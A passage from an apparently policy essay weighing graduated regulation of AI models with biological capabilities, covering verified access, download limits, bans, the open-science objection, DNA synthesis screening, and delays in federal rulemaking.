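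Governments already have enough evidence to justify the measures in the first two rows. The case for verified access is less clear-cut but still good. The 2025 novice trial could not exclude a doubling, and Anthropic can no longer give assurances about how much its models help experts. The Microsoft researchers set a useful example by publishing their main findings openly and letting scientists apply to a separate organisation for the sensitive details. Specialised biological tools are less well protected, and few have any safeguards.

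Limits on downloading a model are hard to defend on their own, but easy to defend when verified online access already works. Suppose a rival will publish a model as capable as the virology model in six months, whatever the regulator does. On the earlier figures, withholding the virology model completely until then avoids 500 expected deaths but gives up 1,000 lives that medical research would have saved. If vetted scientists can use it online and keep 90% of the benefit, the limit gives up only 100 of those lives.

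Some bans need less evidence than milder measures do. Banning mirror bacteria requires less evidence than vetting every user of a popular AI model, because the ban takes nothing away from anyone. Banning AI models that can discuss virology would require far more than either, and the trials so far don't justify it.

### The objection from open science

Many scientists think that secrecy does more harm than misuse. Open data lets other researchers find mistakes and people outside rich institutions contribute. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, vaccine developers began designing vaccines within days, without waiting for samples. A vetting system that delayed them by a month could have led to a great many more deaths.

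This is a powerful argument against restricting genomes during an outbreak, and a good one against broad limits on downloads. Verified access also tends to favour well-known universities, so a regulator should measure how many applicants from smaller institutions and poorer countries it turns away, and how long the others wait. But the argument has little force against screening, because screening applies only when someone orders the physical material and leaves scientists free to read and publish what they like. The July 2026 policy similarly exempts most purely computational research and applies once somebody plans to make the organism.

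### Should controls on materials come first?

Many biologists share Dean Ball's preference for regulating DNA synthesis and laboratories before AI models. Mehta and Hopkins call synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a computer design into physical material. That order is right because screening is cheaper than restricting models, the evidence for it is older, and it works against attackers who never use AI.

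It is less convincing as a reason to rely on screening alone. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, whom 王 also quotes, points out that there are other ways to create dangerous pathogens, and she also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. The Microsoft study is also evidence that better AI can weaken screening. If screening stopped 70% of attacks and a model's safeguards independently stopped 70%, only 9% would get past both, compared with 30% for either alone. The two won't be fully independent, because a skilled attacker is more likely to defeat both, but relying on screening alone would make sense only if the model's safeguards added almost no protection.

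### Are graduated measures too slow?

Others think step-by-step regulation will be too slow. In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended requiring federally funded scientists to use suppliers that screen. That rule will come fully into force in October 2027, almost 21 years later. The 2024 framework would have imposed it sooner, but Trump's order sent the framework back for revision with a 90-day deadline. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained that more than 400 days had passed without a clear sign of the replacement. AI companies released several generations of models in that time.

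The record supports the complaint, but it doesn't support jumping straight to drastic measures. The 2025 order took that approach by suspending a whole category of research at once. Scientists then waited more than 14 months for a policy that defined the category, while screening had no working federal rule. Speed depends more on what happens when officials miss a deadline. S. 3741 gives the Commerce Department a year to write its rules but has no provision for a missed deadline. Congress could add one that applies the NIST standards for federal grant holders to every supplier until the department finishes its rules.
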